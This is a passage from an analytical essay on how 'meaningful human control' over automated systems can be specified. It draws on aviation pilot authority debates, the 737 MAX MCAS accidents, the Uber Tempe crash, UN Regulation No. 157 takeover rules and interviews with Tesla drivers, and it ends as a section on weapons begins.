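Tracking is the more ambitious of the two conditions, and designers cannot apply it until they know what a "reason" is. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that writers use the word for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. He regards this as a source of flexibility, but it also leaves open whether a system should track the reasons people act on or the reasons they really have, a question that the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, one of Cavalcante Siebert's co-authors, raised in 2022.

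Philosophers call the first kind motivating reasons and the second kind normative reasons. Suppose a patient thinks a plate of pasta contains 80 grams of carbohydrate when it contains 40, and enters 80 into the pump. The patient's belief is a motivating reason for a large dose, while the actual contents of the plate are a normative reason for about half as much. A pump that tracks motivating reasons delivers what the patient asked for, which could be dangerous. One that tracks normative reasons might deliver part of the dose and wait to see whether the sensor shows the expected rise in glucose. Each design would satisfy some reading of the tracking condition.

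Veluwenkamp argues that the relevant reasons are normative ones. People with an addiction act on motivating reasons, their cravings, but lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have for stopping. If meaningful human control takes its authority from theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, it has to concern normative reasons too.

This seems right as a reading of the philosophy, but it has awkward results. The commander who launches an unlawful attack has a motive, but arguably no good reason. On Veluwenkamp's reading, her weapon would then fail the tracking condition, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used it as an example of a system that passes. An engineer would get opposite answers about whether a machine should obey an informed operator with bad intentions.

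A further problem is determining whose reasons the system follows. Some of the theory's proponents use tracking to identify who is in control, which they take to be the person whose reasons the system follows. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. The patient, the doctor and the manufacturer all have reason to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, so the pump's response to that reason does not show which of them controls it or should answer for it.

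Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Proponents could insist that reasons belong to particular people, which would conflict with those moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the condition. Or they could let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, which he prefers. This last solution is tidy, but it turns tracking into a requirement that the machine respond correctly to whatever matters morally, and a machine might do that without being under anyone's control. Kozlovski accordingly describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals and values. That requirement is too broad to impose on a pump or a hiring program all at once.

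Kozlovski adds a difficulty that would remain even if everybody agreed on which reasons count. The balance of reasons may not favour a single course of action, which he calls reasons underdetermination. In his example, an HR executive named Herbert hires Abigail and turns down April. Suppose that Abigail has more experience, April has better ideas, and neither is the better candidate overall. They may not be exactly equal either, since one more month of experience would not make Abigail the clear winner. A program that has to rank them will still put one first, so its ranking must depend on something other than the balance of reasons, perhaps a weighting that a programmer chose for convenience.

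Kozlovski argues that such cases cause trouble for both conditions. Here, the ranking does not track any reason for preferring Abigail, because there is none. If Herbert follows it, he may believe that he hired the better candidate, and he will have no good explanation to give April. The program could instead report when two candidates are too close to rank and leave the choice to Herbert. A tester could check that it does so only after someone had decided what counts as too close.

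### A framework for others to complete

Defenders of the general approach can reply to most of these objections that they never meant to supply finished requirements. Calvert offers his framework as a starting point, to be filled in with the characteristics of each domain, and considers the breadth of meaningful human control a strength. According to Kozlovski, the theory is deliberately vague about how well the responsible person must understand the system, so that designers can adapt it to different settings. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect requirements to vary between domains but think that a common set of properties can still inform both engineers and regulators. Liu and Xu also do not regard meaningful human control as a "specific, actionable theory", but they hope that engineers will translate it into practical terms.

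The reply is reasonable. Engineers often fill in the details of general frameworks, and a more specific general rule can easily be worse. Liu and Xu themselves propose such a rule. AI may make routine, low-risk decisions alone and propose moderate-risk ones under human supervision, but in high-risk operations, such as controlling a surgical robot, it should only support the people who make the final decision. This rule is much easier to apply than the tracking condition. But an insulin pump's error can kill, so the pump would presumably count as high-risk, and the patient would have to approve every adjustment through the night. The general frameworks avoid this mistake because they leave open which decisions a person must approve.

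Still, the reply works only if the framework itself helps designers fill in the details. Calvert's example of adapting his framework to a domain is AI that diagnoses patients. He suggests that physicians should review and approve each diagnosis before making treatment decisions, that the system should alert them when its confidence is low, and that somebody must define whether physicians, hospitals or suppliers hold ultimate responsibility. These suggestions are sensible, but the nine principles do not explain why a person should approve every diagnosis and not every dose of insulin. The explanation comes from facts about medicine. A physician usually has time to think about a diagnosis and knows things that the program does not, whereas a sleeping patient has neither advantage when a dose of insulin is due.

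The general account seems to do best at finding what a design has left out, such as the rejected applicants whom the manager never sees or the phone that can silence an alarm, and worst at deciding how a person and a machine should divide a task. To test the defenders' claim fairly, researchers could give several teams the same pump and the same five steps, then compare their requirements with those written by teams that had only medical guidelines. Calvert's paper does not include such a test, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate their properties with scenarios they wrote themselves.

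## What did aviation learn from keeping the pilot in command?

Airliner designers have worked for decades on the principle that the pilot is in command. This general principle of control has been tested for much longer than any of the Delft frameworks, and investigators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. In aviation, "command" means that one pilot directs one flight and answers for its safety. This is narrower than the EESC's "human in command" because it leaves out whether society should have airliners at all.

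By the end of the 1980s, accident rates in US air transport were steady or falling, but several accidents seemed to come from misunderstandings between crews and their automation. The airlines' trade association complained that the industry had no "scientifically based philosophy of automation" for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, tried to supply one for NASA. He started from the axiom that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and so must be in command. He then drew out what command requires:

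- The pilot must be **involved**, either by flying the aircraft or by directing the people and machines that do.
- To be involved, the pilot must be **informed**, continuously, about the state and progress of the flight.
- The pilot must be able to **monitor** the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must therefore be **predictable**. A pilot can recognise a failure only by knowing what normal behaviour looks like.
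- The automation must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too.
- Each must know what the other **intends**, since otherwise neither can tell a mistake from a deliberate action.

Billings also asked why an airliner should have a pilot at all, since automation could already do most of the work. He answered that weather and mechanical failures are too unpredictable, and that people are better at reasoning under uncertainty.

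A designer can turn each item on this list into a question about a particular cockpit. In the Airbus A320, for example, the two pilots' sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The thrust levers also stay still when the computer changes the thrust. Under the requirement to inform the pilot, a designer would ask how the crew would notice each other's sidestick inputs or a change in thrust. Billings thought that pilots could usually get what they needed from the displays, and that there might be no single best design. He wrote that his paper "does not purport to be a designer's handbook".

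### Hard and soft limits

The A320 was also central to a larger disagreement about command. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers relay the pilot's commands to the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so designers can decide what happens when a pilot commands too extreme a manoeuvre. Pulling up hard, for example, loads the wings, and engineers measure that load in multiples of gravity (G). Airliners have a design limit of 2.5 G, with a safety margin up to about 3.8 G.

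Airbus chose hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from exceeding 2.5 G, stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. As the pilot approaches a limit, the controls become heavier and warnings come on, but the pilot can go past it by applying more force. The 777 also has a guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control.

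*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) presents the dispute through John Lauber, who headed an Airbus safety office, and Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association. Lauber argued that most fatal accidents happened because crews flew a working aircraft into the ground or lost control of it, and that hard limits help prevent both. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft, and it will climb about as steeply as it safely can. Few airline pilots ever experience close to 2.5 G, so Lauber saw little reason to let them exceed it in an emergency.

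Rogers replied that excessive G may damage an aircraft, but that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He wanted a button that would give the pilot an extra half G. Lauber objected that this could turn a near-stall into a stall, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use such a button. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) also appeals to US law. Rule 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. If software overrules the pilot, the pilot is still responsible but may no longer have that authority.

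Billings anticipated this difficulty. He warned that hard limits put designers "in the position of ultimate command", but he did not reject them. The principle does not settle whether a pilot should be able to exceed 2.5 G. Lauber and Rogers disagreed about this even though both knew the principles well and had helped to improve them, as Billings's acknowledgements of their help with the drafts show.

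### Can accidents settle it?

Both sides cited the same accident. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft then rolled over and fell to about 9,000 feet in two minutes. The crew pulled around 5 G, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they recovered and landed in San Francisco. For pilots like Rogers, this showed why a crew may need more than 2.5 G. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and would never have got into the dive. Both could be right, but Billings pointed to a failure earlier in the sequence that had little to do with G, which was that the crew did not know the autopilot was running out of authority.

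Rogers had a better case against lock-outs in general, which was that designers who try to remove pilot error may replace it with their own. In 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and began to slide on the water. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, its software allowed it only when there was enough weight on both main wheels. There wasn't, so the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran out of runway. Airbus later changed the logic.

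His committee also ran flight tests, but the results were less favourable to his view. Pilots practised avoiding terrain in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. They reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus, and soft limits gave no distinct advantage. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, because a pilot might some day need performance that the designers had not foreseen. The team called this a subjective judgement, which seems fair, because it could test only the emergencies it had thought of, and the argument for an override is mostly about unforeseen ones.

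Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. Billings noted that emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed a limit are extremely rare. When a limit prevents a stall, there is usually no accident to count. Comparing the overall records of Airbus and Boeing would not help much either, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes, airlines and crew training.

Airbus may have chosen hard limits mainly because of its sidestick, rather than a view about who should be in command. Rogers mentions unpublished research suggesting that gradually heavier controls work badly on a small sidestick. If so, Airbus may have had little alternative. *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) proposes a sidestick that lets the pilot feel the limits approaching. This would keep the pilot better informed, but it doesn't settle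 who should have final authority.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a harder test of the principle, because in both the pilots had the means to override the automation. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

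MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots had no information about MCAS in their manuals or training, according to findings listed by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020).

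On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off with a faulty sensor. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two switches to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. He turned the power back on, the problem returned, and he cut it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

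Boeing then issued a bulletin to flight crews, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive. Both appear as appendices to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a faulty sensor discussed the cutout switches and seem to have used them. But the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the crash, power to the motor was apparently on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

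The NTSB compared these flights with the assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment:

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls | Other alarms came on at the same time, and the three crews responded differently |
| Countering it would not need exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level |
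| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement |
| Trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised | Neither accident crew began it at the first movement |

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it had simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that might cause it. On the real flights, the same fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had a harder problem to diagnose than those in the simulator.

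Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training pilots need, so this optimistic assumption lowered the reliability required of the equipment. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the evaluation in a simulator and kept the same classification.

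The NTSB did not assess the pilots' actions, as its chairman pointed out. The Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they saw Boeing as the catalyst but thought the accident would not have happened without the other factors. One problem was that a maintenance workshop had introduced a 21-degree error into the replacement sensor, and its tests had missed it.

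### Would the principle have caught it?

MCAS broke several of Billings's requirements. Boeing had not told pilots that it existed, so they could not predict that it would start again after five seconds or know what it was meant to do. They could see a wheel in the cockpit turn as the stabiliser moved, but they could not tell from this why the stabiliser was moving.

However, the pilots remained in command in the sense that they could override MCAS. The cutout switches worked, and one crew used them to save the aircraft. An engineer who checked only whether pilots could override the system would have approved it. This is a problem for Rogers's argument, because an override helps only a pilot who can work out what to override. The case does not support hard limits either, because a system that acted on the same false reading and had no cutout would have been more dangerous.

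A reviewer using Billings's list would probably have objected to leaving MCAS out of the manuals, but it is less certain that they would have objected to anything else. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise the problem from the turning wheel, the change in flight path and the heavier controls. That seemed to answer the question of how the pilot is informed. The answer proved wrong when a sensor failed and pilots faced a full set of alarms, and Billings's list does not specify a test under those conditions.

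The specific rules did not catch the problem either. One US rule already required alerts to be understandable in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". Another required that pilots be able to counter a control failure without exceptional skill. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the rules on flight controls, and FAA guidance told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2019) criticised both the assumptions in that guidance and Boeing's use of them. The summary *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* lists seven recommendations, the first of which concerns the MAX assessments in which Boeing had assumed that pilots would act immediately and appropriately.

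The principle might have been most useful to whoever wrote the guidance. A writer who took "informed" seriously could have asked what a pilot would need to know to act immediately, and whether the pilot would know it with several alarms going off.

### New rules for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for aircraft systems that use AI. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 and consulted on it for three months, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wants detailed specifications that reflect the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods the regulator accepts in advance for meeting a specification.

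EASA classifies AI by its role alongside people. Level 1 AI assists a person, while Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration between people and AI, which EASA also calls human-AI teaming. The 2025 proposal covers both levels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit this generic framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. So even within one industry, EASA expects general requirements to need further work before they apply to a cockpit or a control tower.

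Level 3, advanced automation, is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) explored it in a draft concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. At this level, the person using the system may be far away or absent during the operation. EASA still calls its approach "human-centric". Billings would have disagreed about some of these systems, because he held that a fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred. He thought a remotely flown aircraft still needed a pilot who was involved and informed. If there is no pilot, even a remote one, his list applies to nobody, and control has to come from designers, operators and regulators.

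The older lessons may still apply at Levels 1 and 2. *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Guidelines* (2021), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, urges developers of autonomous aircraft to study twentieth-century accidents to avoid repeating them.

### What made the principle usable

To find out what command required of pilots in practice, Billings divided their work into controlling the aircraft's attitude, controlling its flight path, managing its position, managing its systems and communicating. For each task, he considered a range of arrangements, from flying by hand to letting the automation run by itself. In "management by consent", the automation may carry out a phase of the flight but needs the pilot's consent before starting the next. The A320 worked this way at the start of a programmed descent. In "management by exception", the automation goes ahead unless the pilot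 objects. Both arrangements are much easier to build and test than "command", though Billings worried that pilots might come to give their consent without thinking.

Task analysis also helped designers decide what to leave to people. On the MD-11 airliner, McDonnell Douglas did not fully automate any action that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight. The rule is short enough to remember, and an engineer can apply it to each action on a list.

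Simulators let researchers watch pilots deal with failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the air. But as the Boeing 737 MAX showed, a simulator test can reveal that pilots misunderstand a system only if it includes the failures that would expose the misunderstanding.

Incident reports can reveal some circumstances that designers miss. Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* that Billings was one of the main people behind the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets US pilots report mistakes and near misses in confidence. The crew of an Indian Airlines A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 seem to have noticed too late that the automation was in an unsuitable descent mode. Incident reports described other crews who had made similar mistakes but recovered sooner. Reports also suggested that pilots had come to rely on some alarms to notice problems, although designers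 had meant those alarms as a backup. A pilot who reports that the automation did something unexpected has lost some control, even if nobody was hurt, and most attempts to refine human control lack this kind of evidence.

Certification gives a regulator the power to act on such evidence, by refusing to approve an aircraft or by changing what pilots must learn. It also lets the regulator add requirements over time. Existing rules did not fully cover fly-by-wire controls, so for years the FAA approved them partly through "special conditions", extra requirements for a particular design. The same conditions came up so often that the FAA asked a working group to consider general requirements to replace them. These would come from experience with particular aircraft, long after people had agreed that the pilot should be in command.

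## How has human control been specified for automated driving?

A car design that relies on the driver's control has to work for people who may never have practised taking over from a machine. Most drivers pass one test, usually in a car with little automation, whereas airline pilots train for years and have to pass regular simulator checks. Researchers at Delft have tried to specify what the driver's control requires, and regulators have written their own rules.

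Both use a scale of automation from SAE International, an association of engineers. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain it through the role of the person in the driver's seat:

- **Levels 0 to 2**: the person is driving. At level 2 the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver has to supervise it constantly.
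- **Level 3**: the car drives itself within its operational design domain, and the person has to take over when it asks.
- **Levels 4 and 5**: the car does not need anyone to take over. A level 4 car can do this only in certain conditions, and a level 5 car can do it everywhere.

The levels of driving automation assign tasks to people without establishing whether people can do them. The Delft group compared the skills each level demands with the skills drivers have and found a critical gap around level 3. It also consulted 11 Dutch driving examiners, who urged manufacturers not to make monitoring the automation a key part of driving, because monitoring takes extensive training and a temperament that not everybody has.

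### From a society's values to a driver's intention

Under the tracking condition, a car has to respond to the relevant human reasons, but many people have reasons that bear on the same car. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio devised a "proximity scale" to order these reasons. A society's values and norms, such as not harming people, are at the far, or distal, end. Plans, such as a driver's plan to go home, are closer in. The driver's intention to change lanes now is at the near, or proximal, end. Calvert explains that distal reasons describe why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons describe how it applies one.

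The scale can help designers decide where to place a reason. In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George give the example of a car whose sensors work badly in low light. Its designers can respect the distal reason of not harming people by limiting the car to daylight, and the law can ban its use outside that limit. In another example, double-parked cars block an automated car, which will not cross the solid line in the middle of the road. A traffic control centre could give it permission to cross. Engineers can test both arrangements once somebody has defined daylight and decided who may give permission.

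However, the scale does not determine which of two conflicting reasons should take priority. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, imagine a driver in a hurry who wants to ignore a stop sign. They hope the car would stop anyway, which gives priority to the distal reason. But in the solid-line example, an operator may set aside a general rule for one particular car. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that choosing the relevant people and reasons is mostly a matter for society, and that nobody should standardise the choice once and for all.

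The group has also tried to express tracking in equations. Calvert and Mecacci modelled an automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The model showed that designers can optimise a car for stated human reasons. But researchers knew too little about many of the links between reasons and behaviour, so the equations relied on assumptions. They also left out society's changing values and how these affect the amount of danger people accept.

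### Scoring the people in the chain

Tracing has produced something closer to a measurement. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, broke the car and its driver down into components so that they could follow the chain of control. The resulting method, the "evaluation cascade", scores four aspects on a six-point scale that runs up to 5:

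Human control of automated driving has been specified by asking how far someone exerts operational control over the vehicle, how far a person is involved, how well that person can understand and use the system, and how well they can understand their moral responsibility for it.

The evaluator scores each person on each aspect and keeps the highest score, on the grounds that one person who does something perfectly may be enough. The scores then cascade downwards, because a good score cannot make up for a bad one earlier in the chain:

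critical score = the lower of (highest score for this aspect, critical score for the previous aspect)

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report the result for a "dual-mode" vehicle, which either a person or the automation can drive:

| Aspect | Critical score |
|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 |
| C. Understanding of the system | 2 |
| D. Understanding of moral responsibility | 2 |

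The last critical score is the final score, so the vehicle gets 2 out of 5. It was fairly easy to establish who or what was operating the vehicle, but much harder to find anyone who understood its effects in practice. A designer could use this to decide to spend money on training and displays before spending it on another control.

The scores are the evaluators' own judgements, so two evaluators might score the same vehicle differently. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the evaluation subjective and present the scale as a way to put some numbers on a purely qualitative assessment. They leave open how high a score somebody needs before we can fairly hold them responsible, so an approval authority would have to choose its own pass mark.

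The arithmetic has a problem too. Suppose that a vehicle scores 5 for the first two aspects, and that two people get these invented scores for the others:

| | Understands the system | Understands their responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 5 |
| Designer | 5 | 1 |

Each column contains a 5, so the vehicle gets a perfect final score even though nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. The same responsibility gap arose with the autonomous weapon, whose programmers understood it and whose commanders expected to answer for it. The evaluator could easily avoid the mistake by taking each person's lowest score and then the highest of those, which here would be 1. But a regulator who saw only the original final score would not know that anything was wrong.

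### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The NTSB, which also investigated the 737 MAX assumptions, reconstructed the last seconds in its final report of 2019:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
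| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle again, and then switches repeatedly between the two |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
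| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow down and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) |

The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Calvert and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to this crash and to two Tesla crashes. They judged that tracking failed because people have moral, social and legal reasons to want a car to brake or swerve before it hits someone, and this car did neither in time. For tracing, they first considered the operator. She could be expected to know that she might have to answer for a crash, but research on attention suggests that people cannot monitor a machine well for long, so she probably could not appreciate how badly she would do the job. The designers understood the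 limits of the car and its driver, but Calvert and colleagues thought that manufacturers had used disclaimers to shield themselves and did not fully see themselves as responsible. Neither the operator nor the designers therefore met both parts of the tracing condition.

This diagnosis is reasonable and directs attention beyond the operator. But the tracking half adds little, because almost any car that hits a pedestrian will have failed to respond to the reason not to hit her. Calvert and colleagues also extend their conclusion to all cars at levels 1 to 3. Three crashes are weak evidence for that, since they leave out the journeys on which a driver took over in time.

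The NTSB used neither condition and identified more problems that an engineer could fix. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automation was driving. Calvert and colleagues, who had only the board's preliminary report, wrote that the system had dismissed Herzberg as an anomaly, which oversimplifies the failure and implies a different remedy.

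The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video available of its operators. The board also criticised Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

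Both analyses extended from the operator to the company and the authorities. The tracing condition might have helped most before the crash, if someone at Uber had asked whether a person alone in the car could do the job. Applying it would not have revealed that the software discarded positions. Finding that required examining the software or testing it with a pedestrian who crossed in the wrong place.

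### Ten seconds

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was initially 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised it to 130 km/h.

The car signals the driver to take over with a "transition demand". When approaching a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop safely if the driver does not respond. When it detects an unexpected event, it must issue the demand immediately. The demand must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car slows to a stop by itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts slowing, unless there is a severe failure.

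A tester can check all of this with a clock. The regulation also deals with emergencies for which ten seconds would be far too long. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, which is more than twice the sensor range in the earlier example of a car that meets a stationary obstacle. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle imminent collisions itself. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, for instance, the car has to avoid hitting it whenever

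time to collision > difference in speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the other vehicle is travelling 10 metres per second slower, this comes to 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. A driver reading an email could not take over in that time, and the regulation does not require them to.

Regulators can't derive the figure of ten seconds from a general principle of human control, so they need evidence on how long drivers take to resume control. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers under no time pressure needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around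 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

On these figures, ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but not all, and perhaps too short for many to drive well. The longer times come from drivers who had no reason to hurry, so those times probably overstate how long people need in an emergency. Ten seconds is also easier to defend because the car stops if nobody responds. If the driver were the only backup, regulators would have to allow for the slowest driver. Instead, they have to weigh the risk of rushing a driver against the risk of a car stopping in a motorway lane.

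The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must monitor for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. These checks can establish that the driver is awake, but not that they understand what is happening on the road, which the tracing condition would require.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop where 11 invited experts from research, industry and government agreed that expecting a level 3 driver to intervene when necessary was unrealistic and potentially dangerous. The paper describes this driver as someone who must remain vigilant at all times, which is more than Regulation No. 157 requires, so the criticism applies better to a car that needs an instant response than to one that waits ten seconds and then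 stops. The participants also complained that the law gives no clear guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a vehicle or assess it. Regulation No. 157 sets requirements without using that phrase, but only for one function on one kind of road.

UN regulators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft relies less on fixed numbers and would require manufacturers to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and to monitor the vehicle's performance on the road. This suits vehicles that may not have a driver, but it leaves more for manufacturers to argue and authorities to judge. A ten-second rule is much easier to check, but it would make little sense for a driverless taxi.

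### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Most of this work concerns imagined vehicles or crashes, but *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary driving. The researchers used interviews with 103 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both level 2 systems, and analysed the 99 that were not in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers recruited the drivers mainly through Tesla groups on social media, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

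To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They counted the manufacturer's expectation as met if the feature had worked as Tesla describes, and the driver's as met if the driver felt safe and trusted it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both expectations in more than 80 percent of the passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the car had braked for a vehicle the driver had not seen stopping, while others complained of "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist. Some features frightened people even when they worked as designed, for example when a car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

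The same group's earlier analysis of these interviews suggests that feeling safe is a doubtful measure of whether a car responds to the driver's reasons. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues judged separately whether the car had done what the driver wanted when it braked, accelerated, changed lanes or kept its lane. Drivers described 54 instances in which they felt safe, and in 13 of these the car had not done what they wanted. Some felt safe because they could easily overrule the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case it braked suddenly. These drivers had a kind of control, but it came from their readiness to intervene rather than from the car's response to their reasons.

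To assess tracing, the 2025 study examined whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Thirty-nine said they drove with both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they used one. Nineteen explicitly accepted responsibility, and rejecting it was not a common theme. But many were less alert and less ready to act with Autopilot than with FSD Beta, because they trusted Autopilot more. Some put weight on the wheel to satisfy the sensor that checks for hands. Drivers' control was therefore weaker with the system they considered more reliable, even though they knew they would have to answer for a crash.

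Suryana and colleagues concluded that neither system fully satisfies meaningful human control. Their evidence is stronger on what drivers do than on what they understand. They took the criteria for tracing from Tesla's own instructions, and a driver could follow every instruction without knowing when the car is likely to brake unnecessarily. They also assessed only the driver, because Tesla makes the driver responsible, whereas Calvert and colleagues had treated the manufacturer's attempt to hand over responsibility as part of the problem.

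The interviews led Suryana and colleagues to one fairly specific proposal, that cars should remind drivers more strictly to hold the wheel on motorways, where they relax, and less often in cities, where the traffic already keeps them alert. A designer who started from the danger of each road might well have done the reverse. Engineers could test the idea by comparing how quickly drivers respond with and without the stricter reminders. Suryana seems to doubt that such work will ever lead to certification. One of the propositions accompanying his doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, is that nobody will ever hear a system declared fully under meaningful human control, but an approval authority still has to decide whether the car may go on sale.

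## Can one formula for human control cover every weapon?

UN Regulation No. 157 can require ten seconds' notice because it covers one function on one kind of road. Weapons vary far more. A gun that defends a ship against missiles and a drone that searches a town for targets can both fire without waiting for a person, but hardly anybody objects to the gun. This difference is probably the best argument for separate rules for each use.

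Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, made part of that case in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that an abstract concept of control is of little use if it ignores how armed forces operate. They spread control over many people, most of whom finish their work before anyone fires.

NATO divides targeting into six phases. For a planned air strike on an ammunition depot, they might go like this:

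1. The commander sets the objectives and the limits on what forces may attack.
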